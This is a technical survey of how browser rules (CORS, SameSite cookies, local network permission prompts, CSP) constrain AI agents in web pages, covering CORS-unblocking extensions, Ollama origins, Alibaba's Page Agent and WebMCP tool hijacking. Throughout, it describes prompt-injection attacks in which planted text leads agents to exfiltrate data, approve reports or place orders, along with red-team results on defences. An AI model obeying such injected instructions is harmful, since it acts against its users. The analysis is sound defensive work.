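Safari sends fewer cookies with an extension's requests than Chrome or Firefox. *Manifest v3 — fetch with credentials should include Cookies associated with host_permissions* (Aubut-Lussier, 2023) describes a test extension whose background requests in Safari left out `Lax` and `Strict` cookies. A later commenter found that Safari also withheld cookies marked `None` until he turned off its protection against cross-site tracking. According to *SameSite=Lax cookies are not sent along with fetch request from extension* (Gaunker, 2020), Chrome and Firefox both send `Lax` cookies with an extension's requests. A relay that shows an agent the user's inbox in Chrome could therefore show it a login page in Safari.

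Rewriting headers doesn't change the browser's cookie rules, so a page that requests content from another site usually gets the logged-out version. CORS Everywhere's FAQ advises developers who see logged-out content to have their code include cookies in the request. This will often fail in current Firefox, which stores third-party cookies separately for each site the user visits.

These cookie rules give no protection between addresses on the same site. Only the same-origin policy stops the agent described earlier, at assistant.company.com, from reading responses from the personnel system at hr.company.com. An extension that names the agent's origin and allows cookies removes that protection in every browser.

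Requests (c) and (d) show that loosening CORS affects sending as well as reading. Without an extension, the browser didn't send the JSON message because the mail server refused the preflight. An extension can also rewrite the preflight reply so that the browser sends the message. The reply needs a success status too, which a server that doesn't recognize `OPTIONS` requests may not return. The CORS Unblock extension by balvin.perrie has an option that replaces error codes with a success status.

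Code that can read the mail service's responses can also defeat the secret form tokens that the service might use to prevent forged requests. With a relay, or with rewritten headers and a cookie sent with the request, the agent's code can fetch the form, copy the token and submit the form with it.

When one of these extensions is active, an attacker whose injected instructions the agent follows can make it collect more data before sending it out. For example, the attacker could tell the agent to read the personnel system and post the contents to the attacker's server. Even without the extension, the agent could send out data it already had.

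### Protections that remain

Servers that require a password or an API key with every request still do so when an extension loosens CORS. The extension can make a paid API's replies readable, but without a key those replies are only error messages. Servers can also still refuse requests from another site's page by checking the `Origin` or `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, unless the extension changes those headers. Agarwal found 133 Chrome extensions that changed `Origin`, including a video ad remover that inserted a false one, which disabled this defence on the video sites it supported.

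The page's Content Security Policy can still stop the agent from connecting to addresses the policy doesn't list, unless the extension removes the policy. Anti-CORS, anti-CSP removes it by design, and balvin.perrie's CORS Unblock removes it if the user chooses. Rewriting headers does not remove a policy written into the page's HTML. A relay avoids the page's policy without removing it, because the extension's background script makes the connection and the browser applies the policy only to connections made by the page.

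Neither technique changes what the agent can do with the clipboard, which has separate rules. The browser's permission prompt for local network requests also does not depend on CORS headers, so rewriting those headers does not grant the permission.

### One setting for every open page

A user who switches on Allow CORS so that an agent can count GitHub stars also switches it on for every other page, including the news site in the next tab and the advertisements that run there. Every page can then read cross-origin responses that don't depend on cookies. If the extension also allows cookies, every page can read private responses whenever the browser sends the login cookie with the request.

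doliere warned that an attacker who knew a user had such an extension could read data from Gmail, Facebook or a bank. This now overstates the danger for header rewriting, since browsers leave many login cookies out of background requests to other sites. The warning still holds for services that mark their login cookies `None` and for pages on the same site. The attacker doesn't need to know about the extension either, because a page can simply try the request and see whether it succeeds.

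CORS Everywhere reduces this exposure by letting the user limit header rewriting to a list of pages, and Anti-CORS, anti-CSP reduces it by affecting only the hostnames the user selects. Both still let a selected page read from any site.

The opposite risk is that the user forgets to switch the extension off. The Chrome Web Store listing for *Get Around CORS* tells users to disable it during normal browsing. *allow cors* switches itself off after 1, 10, 30 or 60 minutes, according to its listing in the same store. That seems more realistic for someone who has left an agent to work and moved on to other tabs.

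### How many extensions change these headers

Users can also end up with loosened CORS rules without looking for them. Agarwal examined all the extensions he could download from Chrome's store in June 2020, February 2021 and January 2022, about 174,000 to 186,000 each time. He selected those with permission to change headers, then inserted code into each one to record every header before and after the extension handled it. He ran each extension on the sites it was meant for, or on 100 popular sites if it worked on every site.

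Across the three snapshots, 1,129 different extensions changed at least one security header. They most often changed CSP (507 extensions) and a header that prevents other sites from displaying a page in a frame (469). Only 121 changed `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`. The number that changed it rose from 66 in 2020 to 101 in 2022, while the number of extensions Agarwal could test fell by more than half.

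Of these 121 extensions, 110 added the header where the server had sent none. Of those, 84 only ever added an asterisk, and the other 26 named the requesting site. The paper is inconsistent about how many also allowed cookies. It first names one and later counts nine, of which six added the permission for cookies and three changed an existing header to grant it. On either count, the dangerous combination was rare among the extensions that Agarwal caught.

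He probably missed many of the extensions that people install specifically to loosen CORS. His test did not press buttons or change settings, so it could not detect extensions such as Allow CORS, which do nothing until the user switches them on. The study is better evidence about extensions with other purposes. Video Downloader Plus, with more than 800,000 installations, added a wildcard CORS header to every response, which people who wanted to save videos had no obvious reason to expect.

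Agarwal believes that most developers meant no harm. In 2021, he wrote to the developers of 327 Chrome extensions and 47 Firefox extensions. He received 30 replies, 24 of which gave harmless reasons such as loading images or frames from elsewhere. Some developers did not know that changing the headers affected security. By January 2022, 220 of the 327 Chrome extensions still changed security headers. In a separate test on Firefox, 84 of 2,551 extensions with the necessary permissions changed a security header, and 11 of them changed `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`.

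These counts are now dated because the main analysis covered the older interface for changing headers. Extensions built to Manifest V3 can instead give the browser a list of rules, and by June 2022 Agarwal had found 82 whose fixed rules altered security headers. Manifest V3 has not ended the practice, since extensions such as Get Around CORS now use the same kind of rules.

### Whether header changes need their own permission

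Mozilla's developers have argued for years over whether an extension should need a special permission to change security headers. In the original bug report, *Prevent extensions from changing security headers without a separate permission*, kmag described finding code in an extension called Black Menu for Google that opened part of Google Translate to requests from any site. He thought ordinary extensions had no need to do such things, but wanted to allow for security extensions such as NoScript, which tightens a page's CSP to block scripts.

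Mozilla's extension team discussed the idea in 2017 and rejected it. A participant later recalled that the team found the permission very hard to explain to users, doubted that it added much security beyond the permissions extensions already needed, and did not want to break compatibility with Chrome.

An extra permission does little against a dishonest developer, because an extension that can intercept traffic on every site can already read the user's data. But an honest developer who adds permissive CORS headers gives every website the user visits some of that access, even though the user may trust only the developer.

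doliere tested how reviewers saw the matter by submitting an extension called CORSER, which did nothing except loosen CORS. It passed Opera's review. He proposed that an extension should have to declare each security header it wants to change, so that the browser could warn users at installation. A similar proposal in Mozilla's discussion added that reviewers could then identify these extensions and examine them more closely.

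kmag later reopened the bug. Mozilla then planned to restrict header changes for Manifest V3 extensions and to restore the ability behind an explicit permission, possibly with separate consent from the user. The bug is still open. Chrome took a different course. From public discussions among Chrome's developers, Agarwal concluded that Manifest V3 would continue to let extensions add and replace headers, which left it to each developer to do so safely.

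Current warnings don't help users much. Mozilla's store lists the same permission, "Access your data for all websites", for three extensions that work differently. CORS Everywhere can loosen CORS on every page, Safe CORS loosens it in a tab when a page's script requests it, and rxliuli's CORS Unblock waits for the user to approve each pair of sites. A user comparing the permission lists before installing one would see little sign of these differences.

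### Narrower ways to give an agent access

Approving each pair of sites, as in rxliuli's extension, works well for an agent that needs a few known services but much less well for one that follows links, because every new domain brings another prompt and users may start to accept prompts without reading them. An approval for github.com covers the whole domain, and the user can't limit it to public pages. The extension itself needs access to every site, so the user has to trust its developer completely, even if the approved pages get very little access.

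CORS Bypass is designed to require less trust from users. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the extension stays inactive until the user enables it for a domain, and it injects no code into pages. It requests access to the active tab instead of a standing permission for every site.

The user can also limit the damage by installing the extension in a separate browser profile with its own cookies, running the agent there and logging in to nothing else. Pages in that profile can read one another's public responses, but there are no logged-in accounts for them to reach, and the user's normal profile keeps its full protection. This works with any of the extensions in the table and requires no decisions while the agent is running. However, the agent can't use the user's accounts, which rules out tasks like reading email. A separate profile also doesn't hide devices on the local network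 or protect a document that the user has opened in the agent.

A narrow relay does only one job for the page. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, *Inference Bridge* lets websites run an AI model through the extension but not fetch arbitrary addresses. The user can allow a site once, allow it always or deny it, and the API keys stay in the extension. A private proxy server can be just as restrictive if it accepts only a short list of addresses. It is safer for public data because it never receives the browser's cookies for other sites.

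Somebody has to build and maintain a relay or proxy for each service, and an agent that relies on it cannot read a page that nobody planned for. These drawbacks are acceptable for an agent that checks exchange rates every morning. An agent that researches whatever the user asks about can instead use a fetch tool on the model provider's servers, which can read public pages without loosening any rule in the user's browser.

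## The browser's permission prompt for local network requests

A model provider's servers can fetch public pages for an agent, but they can't reach the router in the user's home or a program on the user's computer. The user's browser can reach both, and until recently any public website could make it send requests to them without the user's knowledge. CORS hid the replies from the website and stopped requests that failed a preflight, but the browser sent simple requests without a preflight.

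A single request can do harm. MDN's *Local network access* describes a common attack in which a website tries to change a router's DNS settings, which determine where each domain name leads. If this works, the attacker can send the user to a fake version of a familiar site. Many people never change the router's default password, which makes the attack easier.

*ChimeraX REST remotecontrol*, a question to the developers of the molecule viewer ChimeraX, also describes a page that could send requests but not read the replies. The writer's tutorial page sent commands to ChimeraX on the same computer. The browser recorded a successful response, but the page's code received only "Failed to fetch".

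Chrome, Edge and Firefox now ask the user for permission before letting a public page contact the local network or the user's own computer. This restriction, called Local Network Access, is one of the few browser rules that limit where a page can send data.

### How the rule works

WICG's *Local Network Access*, a draft from a group in which browser makers develop new web features, sorts IP addresses into three address spaces:

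- **Loopback** addresses lead back to the computer itself. The usual one is 127.0.0.1, also known as `localhost`.
- **Local** addresses have meaning only within the current network. Examples are 192.168.0.1, which many routers use, and addresses that start with 10.
- **Public** addresses are all the others.

The browser records which space a page came from and prompts the user for permission when the page sends a request to a less public space, such as from a public page to a router, or from an office intranet page to a program on the user's computer. WICG notes that Chromium, the open-source project Chrome and Edge are based on, so far enforces the rule only for public pages.

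The browser checks the IP address it has connected to, so a public-looking name such as printer.example still triggers the prompt if it resolves to a local device. The check also counters DNS rebinding, in which an attacker first points a domain name at a public server and later at a local address.

Only a page in a secure context, which usually means one loaded over HTTPS, can request the permission. In Chrome, requests from other pages fail without a prompt. According to Chromestatus's *Intent to Extend Experiment*, Google let websites temporarily opt out of this requirement and extended the opt-out to Chrome 152.

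Chrome 145 split the permission in two (Chao, 2026, *Intent to Ship*). The `loopback-network` permission covers the user's own computer, and `local-network` covers other devices on the local network, so a user can let an agent use a model on the same machine without giving it access to the router.

An earlier Google design, Private Network Access, relied on the device to approve a preflight request. Google abandoned it after difficulties with the rollout. Asking the user also works when the local program is untrustworthy. In one tracking method that WICG describes, a website and an app on the same device cooperate to identify the user, so the app would have approved the preflight.

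Thompson (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, confirms that Chrome requires no permission for requests that navigate a whole tab, so users can still open their router's settings page normally. If the browser let an agent's page open a new tab, the page could therefore send that tab to a router address with a command in the URL. WICG acknowledges that navigations can trigger forged requests and suggests requiring permission for navigations too.

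### Which browsers ask

Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142 in October 2025. It covered `fetch()`, content such as images, and navigation inside frames. Edge followed in version 143, which Devicebase dates to 4 December 2025. Chrome 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets in 2026. Chrome Platform Status lists Chrome 154 as extending it to Background Fetch, an interface for long downloads that sites could otherwise have used to avoid the prompt.

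Firefox first applied the restrictions in version 149 to users who had chosen strict tracking protection, then began a gradual rollout with version 151. They became the default for everyone in version 153 on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026). Firefox 154, dated 18 August in MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers* (2026), extended them to WebSockets. That change, smayya's *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, left the tests for WebTransport, a newer type of two-way connection, switched off.

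Firefox may be more lenient than Chrome about secure contexts. Mozilla's *154.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026) lists a fix for local connections that failed without a prompt on some HTTP sites, which suggests Mozilla intended the prompt to appear on those sites.

Safari has no prompt yet. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, July 2026) proposed code for the check in WebKit. Until the prompt is built, that code refuses any request that would need it.

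Android apps that display web pages in WebView, a built-in browser component, are also an exception. WebView grants the permission automatically, so a user who opens an agent's page inside such an app sees no prompt from WebView.

### An agent page that uses a local model

Ollama runs language models on the user's computer. It accepts requests at 127.0.0.1 on port 11434, which other computers cannot reach by default. Suppose the page at https://agent.example sends it a conversation as a `POST` with a JSON body. The request has to pass these checks:

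1. The page must be a secure context. agent.example uses HTTPS, so it is.
2. The browser applies its mixed-content rules, which normally prevent an HTTPS page from making plain HTTP requests. It makes an exception for `localhost`, because that traffic never leaves the computer.
3. The browser connects to Ollama, recognizes a loopback address and asks the user for permission. If the user refuses, the request fails.
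4. The JSON body triggers a CORS preflight. Ollama compares the `Origin` header with its list of allowed origins and refuses the preflight if agent.example isn't on it.
5. If Ollama accepts, the browser sends the conversation. The page can read the model's answer only if the response includes a CORS header that permits agent.example.

If the page has a Content Security Policy, that must allow the connection too.

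With Ollama's default settings, the request fails at the fourth step. ObjectGraph's *Ollama CORS*, a guide tested with Ollama 0.40.3 in October 2026, shows that a preflight from an unlisted website gets the error 403 Forbidden. To use the agent, the user has to add its origin to Ollama's `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` setting and restart the program:

```
OLLAMA_ORIGINS="https://agent.example" ollama serve
```

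Ollama's list of allowed origins protects more than an ordinary CORS policy does, because Ollama rejects requests from unlisted origins instead of relying on the browser to hide the replies. An extension that only rewrites response headers is little help to the agent, since the model never answers a rejected request.

The second step is harder if Ollama runs on a different computer in the house. Once the user grants permission, the browser relaxes the mixed-content rules for numerical local addresses and for names ending in `.local`. For any other name, it cannot tell in advance that the request is going to a local device, so the developer has to declare this:

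```
fetch("http://models.example:11434/api/tags", {
  targetAddressSpace: "local"
});
```

The browser blocks the request if the name resolves to a public address, so sites cannot use the option to make insecure requests over the internet.

### What an asterisk in OLLAMA_ORIGINS opens

Many users will be tempted to set `OLLAMA_ORIGINS="*"`, which makes Ollama accept requests from every origin. ObjectGraph warns that any website the user visits can then send requests to Ollama from the browser. A hostile site could run prompts on the user's hardware and read the answers. The response ObjectGraph recorded under this setting permits `DELETE` requests as well as `GET` and `POST`, and Ollama requires no password by default.

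Even if Ollama listens only on the user's own computer, websites open in the user's browser can send it requests, because those requests come from the same computer. Page Assist documentation hosted by Mintlify calls the asterisk "generally safe" in this setup because other machines on the network can't connect, but it doesn't account for these websites. In Chrome, Edge and Firefox, each public site still needs the user's permission. With the asterisk, that permission prompt is the main remaining barrier, and it is weaker than a list naming a single site.

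A separate setting, `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`, lets other devices on the network connect to Ollama. Neither the permission prompt nor CORS applies to requests from non-browser programs on those devices.

### Pages opened from localhost or from a file

A page served from `localhost` never triggers the prompt because it is already in the least public address space. Ollama also accepts requests from such a page. A test file in the source code of version 0.5.13, an older release, shows that Ollama adds `localhost` on every port to any origins the user lists.

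WICG is unsure how to classify pages opened from disk and provisionally treats them as local. Thompson says Chromium handles them like `localhost`. Ollama's default list of allowed origins includes `file://*`, but that entry probably doesn't match requests from a local file, since they carry the origin `null`.

| Where the user opens the agent | Does Chrome ask before it contacts Ollama? | Does Ollama accept the origin by default? |
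|---|---|---|
| https://agent.example | Yes | No |
| http://agent.example | No, it blocks the request | No |
| http://localhost:8000 | No | Yes |
| A file on disk | No | Probably not |

Serving the file from a small web server on the same computer solves the problem with Ollama without an asterisk.

These exemptions apply to the whole local network. A page on `localhost` can send requests to the router without a prompt, because the router's address is more public than the page's. WICG reasons that software on the user's device already has the most privileged position on the network. This makes sense for a program whose developer decides where it connects, but an agent may take an address from a web page it has read. The page-visiting tool in Mozilla.ai's Wasm agents, for example, accepts any address the model supplies. If a user opens one of those agents from disk in Chrome, an injected instruction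 could make it send a `GET` request to the router without a prompt.

In an office that routes web traffic through a proxy server on the local network, a public website can also contact other local devices without triggering the permission prompt. Chromium uses the proxy's address to classify the page, so it treats the website as local.

### Why WebSockets need their own check

CORS doesn't cover WebSockets, so a hostile page that opens one to a local program can send messages and read the replies unless the program checks the `Origin` header.

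Software between the browser and the program can undermine that check. Vite, a web development tool, can forward WebSockets to another server and replace their `Origin` header. Vite's *Server Options* warns that replacing the header can expose the connection to forged requests, because the receiving server can no longer tell which site opened it.

The browser's prompt helps when a local program has no origin check or a faulty one. In the *Intent to Ship* discussion (Chromestatus, 2026), a Chrome developer reported that about 0.1% of page loads open a WebSocket to a local or loopback address. Some of these come from websites that use connection attempts to detect fraud, which users are unlikely to expect. Google delayed the WebSocket prompt from Chrome 144 to 147, partly because businesses raised concerns.

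### Page Assist and the rewritten Origin header

Page Assist is a browser extension for chatting with models that run in Ollama. Its requests come from an extension origin, which starts with `chrome-extension://` in Chrome and isn't on Ollama's default list of allowed origins. Page Assist's *Ollama Connection Issues* explains that the extension gets around this by rewriting the request headers. This change makes the server accept the request, while CORS-loosening extensions change the server's response so that the browser accepts it.

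The automatic rewriting works only for `localhost` and 127.0.0.1, but it still interferes with other software. Page Assist's *Extensions Causing Issue with Other Websites* lists Intel Driver & Support Assistant and the Box Tools website as affected. Intel's site appears to communicate with a program on the user's computer. In the Brave forum thread *Intel® Driver & Support Assistant*, a user got the site working by granting it access to `localhost`.

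The likely explanation is that Page Assist also rewrites the header on requests from Intel's page, and Intel's program then rejects them as coming from the wrong site. If so, the extension also weakens Ollama's protection, because a request from any website could reach Ollama with an origin that Ollama accepts. The browser would still ask the user first, and CORS might hide the reply.

Users can switch the rewriting off, after which Ollama may return 403 errors. Page Assist's suggested fix is to set `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` to an asterisk. It is safer to add only the extension's own origin, which Ollama's *FAQ* says is possible. This is harder in Safari, where an extension's origin changes each time the browser starts, according to vsr4493 (2022), in *[web extensions] Allow header modification for origins with host permissions using declarativeNetRequest*. A Safari user may therefore have to allow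 all extensions.

### One permission for many actions

The prompt lets users decide whether a site may connect, but not what it may do once connected. WICG leaves the scope of the permission to browser makers. They could limit it to one device or program but have generally made it much broader. Edge's prompt requests permission to "look for and connect to any device on your local network", according to Recast Software's *Apps greyed out after Edge update*. For each site, Firefox has one setting for all apps and services on the computer and another for devices on the network.

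Suppose the user allows agent.example to contact Ollama and also has ChimeraX running with its remote control enabled. The agent later reads a web page with an injected instruction to send ChimeraX a command. The site's existing permission covers other programs on the computer as well as Ollama, so the browser doesn't prompt the user again. CORS hides the reply from the agent, but ChimeraX still carries out the command.

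The permission can also last much longer than the task. When a user selects Allow in Edge, the browser adds the site to a stored list. Firefox's default is more restrictive. According to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*, the answer applies only to the current visit unless the user chooses to have it remembered, though it may still cover hundreds of agent actions during that visit.

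A site's stored permission also stays in effect when the user's laptop moves to another network, where the same local address may belong to a different device. WICG describes this case and suggests that browsers could tie the permission to a particular network.

Refusing the permission can be inconvenient. Recast Software's web application greys out its apps if the user selects Block, and the company's help page says that selecting Allow fixes this. An agent that depends on a local model cannot work at all without the permission, so the user may well grant it before the agent has read anything that could contain an injected instruction.

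## Alibaba's Page Agent, which runs inside a site's own origin

Mozilla.ai's agents cannot read a GitHub page because GitHub has not given them permission. Page Agent mostly avoids this problem because a site adds it to its own pages, so the browser treats its code as part of the site. It is an open-source JavaScript library that a developer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba publishes under the company's name. If a business adds it to its expense system, employees can type what they want done and the agent fills in the forms. The project's README, *Page Agent*, recommends it for business software in which one job can take 20 clicks.

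### How it turns a page into clicks

The developer explained the process in *Show HN*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News in March 2026:

1. The script reads the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the live structure of elements from which the browser draws the page.
2. It reduces the DOM to the meaningful text and numbers every element that a user could click or fill in.
3. It sends this text to the model with the user's request.
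4. The model returns an action that refers to an element by its number.
5. The script simulates the matching mouse or keyboard events, which the browser does not count as user activation, and the cycle starts again.

For an expense form, the text might include these lines:

```
[3] text field: Amount
[4] text field: Description
[5] button: Submit report
```

To submit the form, the model returns `{"click_element_by_index": {"index": 5}}`. The release notes *github alibaba/page-agent v1.4.0* show this format and describe a new check that each action matches the format its tool expects. The check catches malformed actions but not a correctly formatted click on the wrong button.

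With the other built-in tools, the agent can type text, choose from dropdown lists, scroll and ask the user questions. It takes no screenshots and can't drag, hover or right-click, according to ScriptByAI's guide to the library, *Add An AI Agent to Your Web Page with One Script Tag*. A tool that runs JavaScript written by the model is off by default.

Version 1.0.0 of Alibaba's Page Agent, released in January 2026, limits each task to 20 steps by default, according to the package documentation (*page-agent*). Since version 1.3.0, the agent has recorded an error when it reaches the limit (*github alibaba/page-agent v1.3.0*). The limit stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it does little to prevent harmful actions, since submitting a form takes only one step.

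Developers can also register their own tools. This one would let the agent look up a month's expenses without clicking through the site:

```
customTools: {
  list_expenses: tool({
    description: "List the user's expenses for a month",
    inputSchema: z.object({ month: z.string() }),
    execute: async ({ month }) => {
      const reply = await fetch(`/api/expenses?month=${month}`);
      return await reply.text();
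    },
  }),
}
```

CORS still applies when the agent contacts a model at another origin, and Nous Research's integration notes, *Page Agent*, list CORS errors among the most common faults. A proxy on the site's own server prevents these errors and keeps the API key out of the page. For models that run on the user's computer, ScriptByAI gives a command that combines two risky Ollama settings, an asterisk in `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` and `OLLAMA_HOST=0.0.0.0`.

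### Why the same-origin policy does not hold it back

Page Agent runs in the same origin as the data it works on, so the same-origin policy does not block its access. When `list_expenses` runs in the page at https://expenses.company.com, its request goes to the page's own origin, so the browser runs no CORS check on the reply. It would send no preflight even for a `DELETE` request or one with a JSON body. By default, the browser also includes the employee's login cookie, even if marked `SameSite=Strict`.

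The usual defences against forged requests don't stop the agent either. The browser correctly sets the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header to `same-origin`. If the server put a secret token in the form, the browser sends it when the agent submits the form.

The site can mark its login cookie `HttpOnly`, which prevents page code from reading it. Injected instructions then can't make the agent copy the cookie and send it to an attacker. But the agent can still act as the employee, because the browser automatically attaches the cookie to requests the page sends to the site.

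In *The GUI Agent Living in Your Web Page*, a post presenting the project, Simon counts this as a main advantage because the user is already logged in, so nobody has to share a password with an agent on a remote server.

Koshadze (2026) writes in *How to Build an AI Support Agent with Alibaba Page Agent* that the agent can do only what a person could do through the site's interface and can't call the site's server directly. This is true of the built-in tools, although a click often causes the page's own code to call the server. But developers can add tools that call the server directly, such as `list_expenses`.

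Users can also run Page Agent on a site whose owner never added it by using the project's bookmarklet, a bookmark that contains a script instead of an address. Clicking it starts the agent in the current page with that site's origin, unless the site's Content Security Policy blocks the script.

### An afternoon in the expense system

Suppose an employee asks the agent to fill in last Friday's expense report and submit it. The agent reads the form, types the amounts and clicks the button. The server receives an ordinary submission from the employee's account. The next table shows what else the agent could do if the developer has given it tools for making network requests.

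| What the agent tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the reports on the screen | It can, because they are in the page's DOM |
| Read older reports that are not on the screen | It can request them from the site's server with the employee's login |
| Change an amount and resubmit | It can, if the employee could |
| Approve a colleague's report | The server refuses, unless the employee is allowed to approve reports |
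| Read salaries at hr.company.com or the inbox at mail.example | The browser hides the reply unless that server permits the expense system's origin |
| Post expense data to an outside server | CORS does not stop a simple request, though a Content Security Policy can |

Inside the expense system, the limits on the agent come from the server and the agent's own settings. The server can check the employee's permissions, but it can't easily detect whether the employee intended a particular click.

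An attacker can exploit this without any cross-origin request. Suppose a colleague uses a comment on an expense report to tell the agent to approve it, and a manager then asks the agent to summarize the report. If the agent follows the colleague's instruction, it clicks Approve with the manager's authority. An injected instruction could also make the agent copy private notes into a comment that the attacker can read. The data would go only to the expense system's own server, so a policy that forbids outside connections would not prevent this.

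Choi's *Agent Data Injection* describes a similar attack on three other web agents. One fake review on a shopping page made all three click buttons that their users had not meant them to click. Claude for Chrome ordered a product when asked to summarize the reviews. Page Agent was not among the three, but it also reads page text and clicks by itself.

### Other scripts in the same page

Many pages load scripts from several companies, such as for advertising or usage statistics. A script takes the origin of the page that includes it, wherever the file came from, and the browser doesn't isolate it from the page's other scripts. (An advertisement in a frame from another origin is isolated.) A statistics script in the expense system can therefore read the same data as the agent. It can also tamper with the agent, for example by replacing the page's `fetch()` with its own function, as FranzAI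 Bridge does for legitimate reasons.

A Show HN commenter warned that another package could find Page Agent, override its main functions and send the user's security tokens elsewhere. The developer replied that Page Agent has the same privileges as any other JavaScript in the page, so every third-party script poses the same danger.

The reply is correct about privileges, because a hostile script in the expense system could submit false claims without the agent. But the agent also gives some influence to people who can post text in the system even though they can't run code there. And if an agent has powers beyond the page, a hostile script that takes control of it gains those powers.

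WebMCP, the planned interface through which pages offer tools to agents, raises the second problem because the agent may belong to the browser. In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how a compromised advertising or analytics script that shares the site's origin can interfere with the tools of other scripts on the same page. Under the June 2026 draft of WebMCP, such a script could remove another script's tool or replace it with a malicious one of the same name. Each attack succeeded in all 20 trials.

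The defence is a secret handle that a script receives when it registers a tool and must present to replace or remove that tool. With the handle added, both attacks failed in all 20 trials. The defence applies a fixed rule and doesn't depend on a model's judgment, so 20 trials are fairly convincing.

However, a handle proves only that a script registered a particular tool, and a hostile script gets a handle for its own tool too. If it loads before the shop's own code, it can also claim a name such as `checkout` first.

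Lee and colleagues therefore added a second model, a quarantine agent, which checks the tools' descriptions and results for injected instructions but cannot call any tools. A privileged agent, which can call them, receives only what passes this check. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and private data reached the attacker.

| Defence | Successful attacks through tool descriptions | Successful attacks through tool results |
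|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Trust labels based on handles | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantine agent | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels were useless here because the attacker's tool had a valid handle and so counted as trusted. The quarantine agent did far better, with little apparent loss in completed tasks. In the tests with malicious descriptions, it completed 56 of 80 tasks, compared with 61 of 80 without an attack, a difference that was not statistically significant.

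But these attacks used fixed wording. When an attacker knew the quarantine agent's prompt and could revise the attack, 15 of 16 malicious descriptions got through, typically after one rewrite. The attacker moved the bait into the tool's name, and the privileged agent called the tool because the name suited the task. Lee and colleagues suggest delaying every call until the system has checked the names too.

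The defence was also a polyfill, which is JavaScript that imitates a planned browser feature, so it ran in the same page as the attacker's code. Lee and colleagues reasonably expect a version built into the browser to be harder to tamper with. The browser would still need a reliable way to identify which script registered a tool, and the site would need a way to declare which scripts it trusts. They propose both additions to WebMCP but tested neither. When a supposedly read-only tool sends data, their monitor for dishonest tools detects this only after the data has left.

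Page Agent doesn't use WebMCP, so the handles would not protect it. But the experiments support the general objection that scripts in a page can sabotage tools an agent relies on.

### The extension for work across pages

When the browser loads a new page, it discards the old page's scripts, including Page Agent. The library therefore works best in single-page applications, which change their content without loading a new page. For longer tasks, users can install an extension, *Page Agent Ext*, that opens, switches and closes tabs and works in them. Its Chrome Web Store listing showed 10,000 users in May 2026.

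A page can also direct the extension. ScriptByAI explains how it gains access:

1. The user copies an authorization token from the extension's side panel and gives it to the site.
2. The page saves the token in `localStorage`, a store that the browser keeps for each origin.
3. The page calls `window.PAGE_AGENT_EXT.execute()` with a task in ordinary language and the address of a model.

In Simon's example, a page uses the extension to compare the top three Amazon results for "wireless keyboard". The extension works in a real Amazon tab and returns the comparison to the page. Amazon's server doesn't have to permit the page's origin, because the page never requests Amazon's data itself. The tab also has the user's normal login, so browser restrictions on cookies in background requests don't protect the account.

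The page could also have the extension retrieve the latest messages in the user's webmail. Once a page has the token, the same-origin policy no longer protects other sites' data from that page. The page also sets the model's address, so a malicious page could presumably specify its own server, and the extension would send that server the text of each page it visited.

The sample code in ScriptByAI's guide includes an instruction to store the token only in trusted apps. But every script in those apps can read `localStorage`, including advertising and analytics scripts. A compromised script could take the token and use the extension to reach the user's other accounts. The developer's argument that all scripts have equal privileges fails here, because a script needs the token to use the extension this way.

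A stolen token may also work on other sites. Navvy's *Architecture Overview* describes an extension that seems to be derived from Page Agent's, since both give pages an object with the same name. Navvy's extension has a host permission for all sites and activates the object in any page whose token matches its own. If Page Agent's extension works the same way, an attacker could save the stolen token on a different website and gain access when the user visits it.

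When an agent works across sites, text from one site also stays in the model's conversation as the agent moves to the next. Lee and colleagues tested an agent that had received an injected instruction to make a bank transfer and then moved to another page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs, and in 70% even after they removed the first page's tools. The attack failed when they also invalidated the trust labels on the text those tools had returned.

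In *Show HN*, the developer acknowledged that the extension is riskier than the library, described its authorization system as simple and invited others to review it.

### The case for agents inside applications

*Show HN* argues that most agents treat websites as passive targets, which leaves web developers no say in how agents use their sites. With an embedded agent, the site's developer chooses the model, instructions and tools. The developer can also mask private data before the model receives it and exclude specific buttons from the agent's list.

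When a participant asked how to keep such an agent safe, the developer said that instructions and lists of permitted elements make the risk "pretty manageable" on a site's own pages. They considered the risk higher on other people's sites and were working on a way for users to step in before sensitive actions.

Instructions are the weaker of these controls. Koshadze, who writes for a company with a competing product, built a demo shop where the agent gives a customer $189 in store credit for a lost package. The agent's prompt includes a rule to get the customer's agreement before issuing any refund. Koshadze warns that a model may not follow such a rule and that the server should check sensitive actions itself. In the shop, for example, the server should check that the package was lost, since a customer could fill in the same refund form without an agent.

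Another participant in *Show HN* proposed limiting the agent to a declared set of actions. Page Agent's settings already allow much of this, because developers can remove built-in tools and register narrower ones. For example, an expense assistant that can list expenses and save drafts, but has no tool for clicking, can't approve a report even if a comment contains instructions to approve it.

Participants also asked about data sent to China, where the free demonstration model runs on Alibaba's cloud service. The developer replied that the demonstration model was only for testing and that the library otherwise sends data to whatever model the site has configured. ScriptByAI estimates that a typical page is about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the chosen provider can receive much of what the user has open.

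Another objection was that browsers with built-in agents will make Page Agent obsolete. One reply was that developers may prefer software they control. An embedded agent is also more secure than one that can read many sites, unless the user has connected the extension. A comment injected into the expense system can make the agent misuse the employee's expense account, but not read their email on another site.

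## Limits on where a page can send data in Co-do, Datasette Apps and Connection Allowlists

An agent running in a web page can read a private document and send it to an attacker's server, because CORS lets the receiving server grant permission. The page's developer can often prevent this by giving the browser a list of permitted destinations. The list protects users when an agent goes wrong on an honest developer's page, but not from a dishonest developer, who would leave it out.

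The established way to limit where a page can send data is a Content Security Policy (CSP). Two projects from 2026, the file agent Co-do and the database plugin Datasette Apps, use CSP to confine AI models and the code they write. Chrome has since added a second mechanism, Connection Allowlists, for routes that CSP leaves open.

### What CSP and sandboxed frames each do

A CSP consists of directives, most of which cover one type of content. Suppose the developer of agent.example wants the agent to contact only its own server and one model provider:

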